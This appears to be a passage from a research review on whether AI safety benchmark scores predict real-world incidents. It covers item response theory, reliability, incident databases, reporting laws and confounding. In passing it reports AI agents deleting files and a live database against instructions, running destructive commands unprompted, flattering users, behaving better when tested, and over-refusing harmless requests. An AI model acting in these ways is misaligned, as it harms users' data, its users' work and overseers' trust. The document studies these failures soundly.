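Even one benchmark can mix several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' responses to 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The data came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, so their scores differed little. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, left enough variation to study.

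Models that pass different items don't necessarily have different tendencies, because some items are simply harder. Stewart and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model two points above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a model two points below it passes 12% of the time. If a single tendency drives the responses, one θ per model should be enough to predict them.

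The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted competing versions of the formula to the rest, and used each version to predict the hidden responses. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which falls as the probability assigned to the correct result rises. The best version with one θ per model scored 0.322. A version with three θs per model, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, scored 0.258. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct result rose from about 72% to 77%. A version with seven θs, one for each subject in HarmBench, scored 0.255, barely better than the version with three.

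The copyright items account for much of the split. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with whether it declines a dangerous request. The estimated tendencies on direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright tendency correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60, respectively. Without the copyright items, a second dimension still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278.

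*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and concluded that models refuse very different harms through a shared mechanism. This fits that smaller gain, although it at first seems to contradict the audit. Refusing dangerous requests may be close to a single property, which HarmBench's total may mix with another.

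Combining different types of request in one score also distorts comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal scores, and the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each of the three request types, the groups differed on only one item. The developers' models may still behave differently, because the narrower scores use the same items, so matching on them can hide a real difference. The analysis also depends on two AI judges and a strict pass mark.

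### Capability in disguise

*Safetywashing* (2024) made the best-known criticism of safety benchmarks, which is that scores on many of them rise with general capability, so developers can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. It tested this by computing each benchmark's correlation with a general capability score. A high correlation was a warning sign, but a low one did not show that the benchmark was good.

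The charge that safety benchmarks measure capability fits some of them well. BBQ, for example, tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias. But across the labels that seemed most entangled with capability (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour), the average gap was only 0.04.

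The scoring rule alone can create the link. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of a model's "unsafe" answers that are correct (precision, P) with the share of unsafe records it identifies (recall, R) as 2PR/(P + R). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had a lower F1 than this program, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly identified in the same answers had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU.

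An agent can also score as safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails, which may partly explain why a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B topped its ranking. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A low completion rate for harmful tasks could result from low capability or from a low propensity to do harm. The distinction matters for forecasting because an agent that tries and fails becomes more dangerous when its developer makes it more capable, while one that refuses does not necessarily. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks measured safety alone, without checking whether the agent could do useful work.

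As a general account of safety scores, though, the charge fails. Wang and colleagues extended part of their audit to 41 models from 12 developers, comparing a combined score on two knowledge tests with two kinds of safety. One was avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios, and the other was resisting jailbreaks:

| Safety outcome | Correlation with capability, original 21 models | Correlation with capability, enlarged group |
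|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models were, if anything, worse at the first and better at the second, but both differences between the groups could be due to chance. The sign of the correlation also varied by developer. For blackmail and leaks, it was positive among models from Anthropic (+0.71) and OpenAI (+0.59) and negative among those from Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00), with only four to eight models from each developer. Three models with nearly the same capability, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, so the knowledge tests do not explain that spread.

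Other comparisons are just as mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general knowledge was better, with a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. The link therefore came from differences between models and between languages, and a model that was unusually knowledgeable in one language was no safer in that language.

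A safety score that correlates with capability may still measure a genuine safety property. Recognising a malicious instruction takes understanding, so models may well get better at it as they become more capable. But because of this correlation, capability could confound any later comparison between the score and harm, so investigators need to measure capability as well.

### One score for several properties

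Safety tests may agree poorly because safety is several properties, a possibility Desai and colleagues raise themselves. Tests of different properties can disagree even if each test is sound. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. These signs need not rise and fall together, so a mismatch between them does not mean that heart rate was measured badly.

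In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors among the 134 with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. The first was how strictly models refuse requests. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, so refusal benchmarks partly reward a general reluctance to answer. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01). The third concerned harm that depends on context.

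Someone could also use the reply to excuse a bad test, by attributing any disagreement to another property. The reply becomes testable when a benchmark's makers name the narrower property in advance and show that independent tests of it agree. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench pass that check. AdvBench, a third set of harmful requests, fits less well because it was grouped with a health benchmark under the third factor.

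If safety is several properties, an overall score depends on how they are weighted. In a hypothetical example, agent A fails 10% of refusal tests and 40% of cheating tests, while agent B fails 40% of refusal tests and 10% of cheating tests. With equal weights, both have a risk score of 25%. If cheating counts for three quarters of the total, A scores 32.5% and B scores 17.5%. Whatever the weights, a software company whose staff never make harmful requests would see four times as much cheating from A as from B. Real averages also hide differences between types of risk. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the six best models averaged more than 83% safe responses, but each responded safely to fewer than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation.

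An overall score can still predict incidents, but the association doesn't show which component is responsible, so it can't support the claim that a particular property causes harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, safety behaviour and the developer's disclosures separately.

Merging properties into one score also weakens the association with incidents. Suppose a score gives equal weight to two uncorrelated properties that vary equally between systems, and only one correlates with incidents, at 0.6. The score's correlation with incidents is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42.

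### How poor measurement hides an association

Random error weakens associations further. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between systems and not from noise. It also equals the correlation to expect between two independent measurements of the same systems. If the errors in the score and in the outcome are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then:

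observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Measurement noise weakens a correlation because a correlation is the variation two quantities share, divided by the product of their separate spreads. Unrelated noise adds nothing to the shared variation on average, but it widens the spread of each quantity it affects. If one measure has a reliability of 0.8, its true spread is √0.8 (about 0.89) of its measured spread, and its noise multiplies the correlation by the same factor.

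Suppose the true correlation between a risk score and the incident rate is 0.6. If the score has a reliability of 0.8 and the incident rate has a reliability of only 0.3, because incident records are often patchy, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.29. A property that accounts for 36% of the variation in true incident rates would then seem to account for less than 9%. With these reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.49.

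A study could easily miss a correlation of 0.29. Wang and colleagues calculated that a study with about as many models as theirs would have only a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. A null result from a study of that size would therefore be weak evidence that a risk score is unrelated to harm. The formula also shows that measuring incidents more reliably would help more than improving the score. Making the score perfectly reliable would raise the correlation from 0.29 to only 0.33, while raising the reliability of the incident rate from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise it to 0.48.

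Reliability depends on both the test and the models being compared. Suppose the true scores of a varied group of models have a variance of 16 and the noise has a variance of 4, for a reliability of 16/20, or 0.8. If a later group of models differ less, with a true variance of 4, the same test has a reliability of 0.5. The three HELM Safety datasets that nearly every model passes have this problem, and so do many other benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely stopped separating the top models.

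Randomness in the models' answers also adds noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts with the combined result of five runs. The single runs matched the combined result 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

Noise does not explain every disagreement between benchmarks, however. Wang and colleagues split each of their three main benchmarks in half, compared the halves, and estimated reliabilities of at least 0.96. At that level, a true correlation of 0.6 between two benchmarks would still appear as 0.58, so the chance selection of test items can't account for the correlation of 0.02 between AgentHarm and R-Judge. The reliability estimates leave out variation between runs, because each model was run only once, and any error that repeats, such as a model behaving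 better whenever it recognises a test.

Errors shared by the score and the outcome can inflate the correlation between them. If the same AI judge grades the test and classifies the incident reports, its errors affect both measurements, and the two may correlate even when the score is unrelated to real harm.

Some researchers reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This requires real estimates of both reliabilities. With an observed correlation of 0.29 and the reliabilities above, the method recovers roughly 0.6. If someone guesses that the incident rate has a reliability of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the estimate becomes 1.03, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

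## What AI incident records count

To check a score against harm, investigators need to know how many incidents each system caused. Most public counts come from databases that people or software compile from news stories, court papers and researchers' disclosures. Each database has its own rules for what to include.

### Four public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project that began in 2020, takes submissions from the public. Its editors accept cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the AIID's count at 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026.

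The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the much larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects news articles in many languages and groups those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, and in autumn 2026 the OECD displayed a total of about 19,051 incidents and hazards. The software can class an event as an incident on weak evidence. It did so for one case of job losses, even though the AI-generated explanation describes the source as unverified and anonymous.

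Curators fill a third database, AIAAIC, by hand. They accept controversies as well as incidents, and cover algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The newest of the four, the Agent Incident Registry, covers only AI agents and other autonomous systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They exclude deepfakes, audits of biased output, and jailbreaks that only produce text. In 184 of the records (38%), someone suffered a consequence. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, so counting every record as a case of harm would overstate the harm by a factor of 2.6. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates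 or rank vendors.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD records, removed duplicates and screened out OECD entries where no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of them, about a third of the total it displays.

Even a clean list of entries doesn't measure the amount of harm, because one entry can cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of such conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025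 entries summarised many cases. One of those entries drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

### From an event to an entry

An incident appears in a database only after six steps: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. If an agent at a real company deleted another team's file, as one did in Gray Swan's test, the deletion would have to pass through all six to be counted.

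Someone first has to detect the loss. If the agent doesn't report the deletion and the company's backup restores the file overnight, nobody may ever know. Slow harms also tend to be missed at this stage, because they rarely happen as a separate event that anyone could report. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the examples of AI companions that damage people's relationships and students who learn less because they rely on AI.

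The team must then attribute the loss to the agent, ruling out a colleague or a faulty disk. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools the system used. Public reports usually lack the most useful material, such as the agent's written reasoning, because it is sensitive. The cause can be unclear even to a developer with full access. When an update made GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes were responsible.

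Knowing which model was involved matters even more for validating a score than for describing an incident. Hoffmann notes that outsiders generally cannot tell which model a system contains. If a report identifies the system that deleted a file only as "an AI assistant", nobody can match the incident to a model's score.

The company then has to record the event. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. The figure may be low because incidents are rare or because organisations fail to notice or record them, and the survey doesn't show which.

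Companies seem to disclose very few AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) in these filings. Filings are meant for investors, so some companies may have disclosed incidents elsewhere, and the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Reporting can be far more complete, as it is in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. Most of these reports come through one central system, and at least ten others fill gaps.

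Whether a database records a disclosed event depends on whether a journalist covers it and whether the database's editors or software find the story. The AIID added 148 entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January, according to Atherton's earlier roundup. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, and these are mostly about AI-generated or manipulated political videos. Atherton had come across reports of election fakes there and searched back through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a sign of how often harm occurs in a country. A similar search elsewhere might have found just as many cases. Stanford HAI also notes that the AIID skews towards English-language media and conspicuous events.

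The last step is to check whether the event fits the database's rules on scope. The deleted file would probably fit the Agent Incident Registry, which has a similar case from July 2025. A coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. A deepfake scam that cost someone their savings would not fit the registry, although the AIID contains many such scams.

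Each of the six steps removes a share of the cases left by the step before. Suppose there are 10,000 deletions like this one. If companies notice 60% of them, trace half of those to an agent and record 40% of the traced cases, 1,200 remain. Suppose companies then disclose 2% of these, the databases capture a quarter of the disclosures, and half of the captured cases fall within scope. The public record would contain 3 deletions. These percentages are invented, but they show how sensitive the final count is to the rate at each step. If companies disclosed 4% instead of 2%, the record would contain 6, and agents would seem to have become twice as dangerous even though the number of deletions was the same.

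### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries for a system is, on average, a product of three quantities:

entries = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × chance that an incident becomes an entry

Only the second is the rate that a risk score is supposed to predict. Dividing by use removes the first quantity but leaves the third, as in this invented comparison:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
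|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 500 |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance that an incident becomes an entry | 1% | 0.4% |
| Entries | 10 | 2 |
| Entries per million tasks | 1 | 2 |

Per unit of use, B is five times as dangerous as A, but its incidents are only 0.4 times as likely to be recorded. B's recorded incident rate is therefore only twice A's (5 × 0.4 = 2). The raw number of entries, which doesn't account for use, makes A look five times as dangerous as B. In general, the ratio of recorded incident rates equals the ratio of true rates multiplied by the ratio of reporting probabilities.

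Incidents are more likely to be reported for some developers than for others. Kumar and colleagues point out that vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in their registry. A developer that investigates its failures and publishes them could therefore have both a low risk score and a long list of incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing trends. If the chance that a harm is recorded stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when they divide one year's rate by the other's. They estimate harm and AI use separately for each year, and decline to classify a harm if the evidence is too uncertain. This works only while reporting habits are stable, and press attention to AI has been changing quickly.

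### Press reports and mandatory reports of driverless cars

California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. These reports offer a rare chance to see what a press-based record leaves out. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared them with the AIID in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They found 75 driverless-car incidents in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025, based on 565 press reports. They found none in 57% of the months, and incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported.

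The two records overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, when the AIID has at most 4 incidents a month and the mandatory reports show up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. To allow for slow reporting, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months either way. The highest correlation was 0.20, and none was statistically significant.

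They then used rules adapted from epidemic monitoring to sort each month into one of six phases, which range from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare incidents under effective control. When they applied the rules to each record separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of months, while the mandatory reports had at least one collision in every month. The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because the paper counts 85 months in a period that spans 74.

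Abraham and colleagues also used a program to detect lasting shifts in each series. It found five in the mandatory reports and three in the AIID, but only the shifts of February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both. The other three shifts in the mandatory reports, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, had no match in the AIID. Some of these probably reflect changes in road testing during the pandemic.

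From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of AIID incidents was flat while incidents per million miles fell, though the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Neither count could have shown a change in this rate without the mileage figures.

The comparison is a little unfair to the press, because journalists have no reason to cover every minor collision. Abraham and colleagues did not check whether the AIID tracks severe collisions better. The AIID cases also include Tesla cars under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Monthly counts this small would correlate weakly even if journalists picked collisions at random. Still, the AIID was almost useless for finding out when California's driverless cars were colliding more often.

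Because their statistical methods had failed, Abraham and colleagues relied on expert judgement instead. They excluded the Tesla cases, focused on California and read the reports for signs that companies were expanding or withdrawing. They highlighted three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. They concluded that experts who know an industry can make well-founded statements about risk from incomplete records.

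That conclusion is hard to carry over to risk scores. The researchers did the reading themselves, in a paper that also analyses the mandatory reports, so it was not a blind test of what experts could infer without those reports. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which leaves miles driven as the main reason for a change in incidents. They say the method detects changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. Validating a score requires knowing whether one system is more dangerous than another for the same amount of use, which this method mostly assumes instead of measuring.

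### An incident index divided by use

Few other AI systems have a public equivalent of miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of times programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. This count gives some indication of how available the tools were, but little indication of how many fakes people made.

A more ambitious attempt appears in a July 2026 paper on insurance for AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wanted an AI version of road deaths per vehicle mile. Their incident index averages four series:

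- AIID entries on generative AI
- OpenAI's figures on complaints, content moderation and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits about generative AI

Their usage index averages the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with double weight on spending. Where possible, they set each series to 1 in 2023.

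By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen 80%, to about 0.2. When Trout and colleagues left out one series at a time, the ratio ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series. They conclude that use is growing much faster than incidents, which fits the idea that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

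The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its data. Press coverage of incidents may rise when AI is in the news or fall as AI becomes routine, and the paper suggests that growing underreporting is the larger effect. Moderation figures rise when a company invests in detection, and they include harm that the company prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers as well as on injuries. Most of the usage figures come from consumers, although the paper is mainly about businesses, which have reasons to hide failures. There are only three yearly data points, and some series have no figures for 2023.

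Underreporting alone could produce the whole result. If the true incident rate had stayed the same while the chance of an incident being reported fell by 80%, the ratio would also have fallen by 80%. Leaving out one series at a time doesn't protect against a bias that most of them share. The result also depends heavily on the choice of series. AIID entries divided by business spending fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025. The only comparison that used a single company's figures for both parts of the ratio, OpenAI's moderation actions divided by ChatGPT messages, fell by 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Because the index covers the whole industry, it can't show whether models with worse scores had more incidents.

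### Which harms a model's score could foresee

Better records would still contain many incidents that no test of a model could have predicted. If we apply Hill's viewpoint of plausibility, anyone who expects a score to predict harm should be able to explain how the behaviour in the test could lead to that harm.

Hoffmann studied more than 200 AIID incidents and identified six paths to harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a system in a particular setting even when it works as designed. Error rates and tests for cheating are relevant to errors by the AI, while tests of refusals and prompt injection are relevant to misuse and attacks. Hoffmann warns that measures aimed only at the model could miss failures of oversight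 and harm from the setting.

The largest count of this kind concerns children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They assigned each incident the one failure most directly involved in the harm:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance and context | 779 | 59% |
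| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Behaviour of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest category, with 398 incidents, was using a system in a way that broke the norms of its setting, such as what is appropriate for a child's age. Jiao and colleagues conclude that model tests are necessary but not enough to anticipate the kinds of harm most often reported for children.

However, the 15% does not estimate what a score could foresee. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. Jiao and colleagues class this as malicious use, but a test could have shown that the app would produce such images. Near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. This counts as a model failure, and a test might have predicted the false alarm, but the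 incident became so serious because nobody had to check the alarm before the police responded.

A generous estimate would add all 228 cases of malicious use and the 146 in which people relied too heavily on a system or were misled by its humanlike design, since tests exist for refusals and companion-like behaviour. That would bring the total to 570 incidents, or 43%, leaving more than half with no obvious connection to a model's score.

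The study relies mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, which cover sudden and shocking events more than slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Two coders independently labelled a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The coders disagreed most over categories within the same broad type, such as broken norms and broken rules, so the totals in the table may be more reliable than the counts for individual categories. Jiao and colleagues ran no statistical tests and make no causal claims. Their rule of choosing the most immediate failure also favours causes close to the victim over decisions the developer made while training the model.

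Plausibility also depends on what the test contains. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark whose 1,054 test cases all involve an attacker. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, such as an agent running a destructive command unprompted, and 87 of them did real harm. InjecAgent does not test for these failures. Its scores might still predict them through a shared cause, if careful developers make agents that resist attacks better and are less likely to destroy files.

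A validation study should therefore use an outcome that matches what the score measures. Suppose 15 of every 100 incidents with one agent come from the model's behaviour, and a second agent misbehaves twice as often but is otherwise the same. For the same amount of use, the second agent will have 115 incidents for every 100 with the first, a rate ratio of only 1.15. The ratio is 2 when only incidents that come from the model's behaviour are counted. Investigators should choose the outcome before they see the results, because otherwise they could keep whichever incidents fit the score. They also need records detailed enough to sort incidents by cause, so the problem of attribution remains.

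### What the new reporting laws will add

Mandatory reporting could improve several of the steps, as it did for driverless cars. California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A deleted file would not qualify, nor would most of the incidents involving children. The laws don't require anyone to publish the reports. They may give regulators early warning of rare disasters, but such events should be too few to test any score statistically.

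The EU's AI Act reaches further. Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a serious incident omits many harms that most people would consider serious, and that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

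Limited access is therefore one obstacle for researchers, and missing data on use is another. Mengesha and colleagues mention no duty in any of the three laws to report how much people use a system. California's rules for driverless cars were so informative because they required reports of both collisions and miles driven. The EU does require providers to monitor their systems after release but does not specify how they should analyse the data. A provider that logs incidents and use could calculate its own incident rates without publishing them.

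Insurers may collect data on both incidents and AI use sooner than regulators do. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool incident data from their customers and work with model developers to track how much each of those customers uses AI. The data would include incidents that never reached the press, but not those that customers failed to notice or chose not to claim for.

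## Strength of association and confounding

Suppose an insurer pools its customers' records and finds that models with high risk scores have three times as many incidents per session as models with low scores. Such a ratio counts in favour of a causal explanation under Hill's viewpoint of strength. Statisticians have since worked out how strong a confounder must be to produce a ratio of that size.

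### Cornfield's inequality

The calculation came out of the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1950 Richard Doll and Hill found that lung cancer was about nine times as common in smokers, even after adjusting for many other differences. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1957 that a hidden gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong the link between the gene and smoking would have to be to explain the whole association.

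Assume that smoking has no effect. Let f₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene, f₀ the share of non-smokers who carry it, and g the number by which the gene multiplies the risk of cancer. The risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers is then

RR = (1 + (g − 1)f₁) / (1 + (g − 1)f₀)

Now let k = f₁/f₀, which is how many times as common the gene is among smokers. For any given k and g, the ratio is largest when every smoker carries the gene, so that f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 1/k. This gives

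largest possible RR = k × g / (k + g − 1)

If k and g are both above 1, the result is smaller than either. A gene therefore can't produce a ninefold difference in cancer unless it is more than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. This condition on k is Cornfield's inequality, and another statistician showed in 1978 that the same condition applies to g.

The textbook applies the formula to a large American study from 1958, in which 397 of 78,954 smokers and 51 of 108,829 non-smokers had lung cancer, a rate 10.7 times as high among smokers. For the gene to explain that difference, at most 9.3% of non-smokers could carry it, even if every smoker did.

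### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced the formula to one number, the E-value. It is the smallest strength that would let a confounder explain away an association if its links to the exposure and to the outcome were equally strong. Setting k and g both equal to E and solving E²/(2E − 1) = RR gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For the American smokers, E is about 21. For a ratio of 2, the highest Hill gave for smoking and coronary thrombosis, E is 3.4. If the ratio is below 1, meaning the exposure seems protective, researchers invert it before calculating E.

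VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study of infants who died of respiratory infections. After adjustment for family income, the mother's education and several other factors, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as infants fed only breast milk. The study had not adjusted for smoking by the mother, which could be associated with both formula feeding and infant death. The E-value for the ratio of 3.9 is 7.3. VanderWeele and Ding also supposed that smoking multiplies the risk of death by 4 and is twice as common among mothers who use formula. This could create a ratio of at most 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6, so a ratio of at least 3.9/1.6, or 2.4, would remain.

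They recommend a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer 1. In the infant study that end is 1.8, and its E-value is 3.0. A bigger sample would narrow the interval without removing any confounding, so the more statistically significant of two associations can be the less robust to confounding. Breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia (p < 0.001) and, in another study, with half the odds of ovarian cancer in the mother (p = 0.006). The leukaemia association had the smaller p-value, but its E-value was only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer.

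An E-value of 7.3 means that a confounder could explain the association away if both its ratios were 7.3, but not if both were below 7.3. One ratio can be lower if the other is higher, provided that both exceed 3.9. A confounder this strong may still not explain the association away, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which everyone in the exposed group has the confounder. The E-value also does not measure how likely such a confounder is to exist.

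### Objections to the E-value

Critics complain that the E-value contains no information beyond the risk ratio it is calculated from. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, agree and add that it can mislead in both directions. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who took anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. After adjusting for all 14 measured confounders, they found a ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the true value. Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, which gives an E-value of 1.79.

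Taken together, the 14 confounders were far stronger than the E-value of 1.79. Patients with the worst combination of characteristics were 261 times as likely to receive a diagnosis as patients with the best, and some combinations were about ten times as common among those who took the painkillers. Anyone reassured by the E-value would have badly underestimated the strength of the confounders. Even so, the confounders inflated the ratio by only 7%, less than their strength would suggest, because the extreme combinations were rare, which the E-value does not take into account.

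In practice, researchers seem to find almost any E-value reassuring. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, collected 516 E-values from 87 papers. According to Sjölander and Greenland, the median was 1.88 where a paper's authors thought confounding was likely to affect the results and 1.82 where they thought it unlikely. One European study of drug use and birth defects, *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, did not consider uncontrolled confounding a major issue because 71.4% of its minimum E-values exceeded 5. *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* warns that automatic calculation "may give an excuse not to think seriously about confounding".

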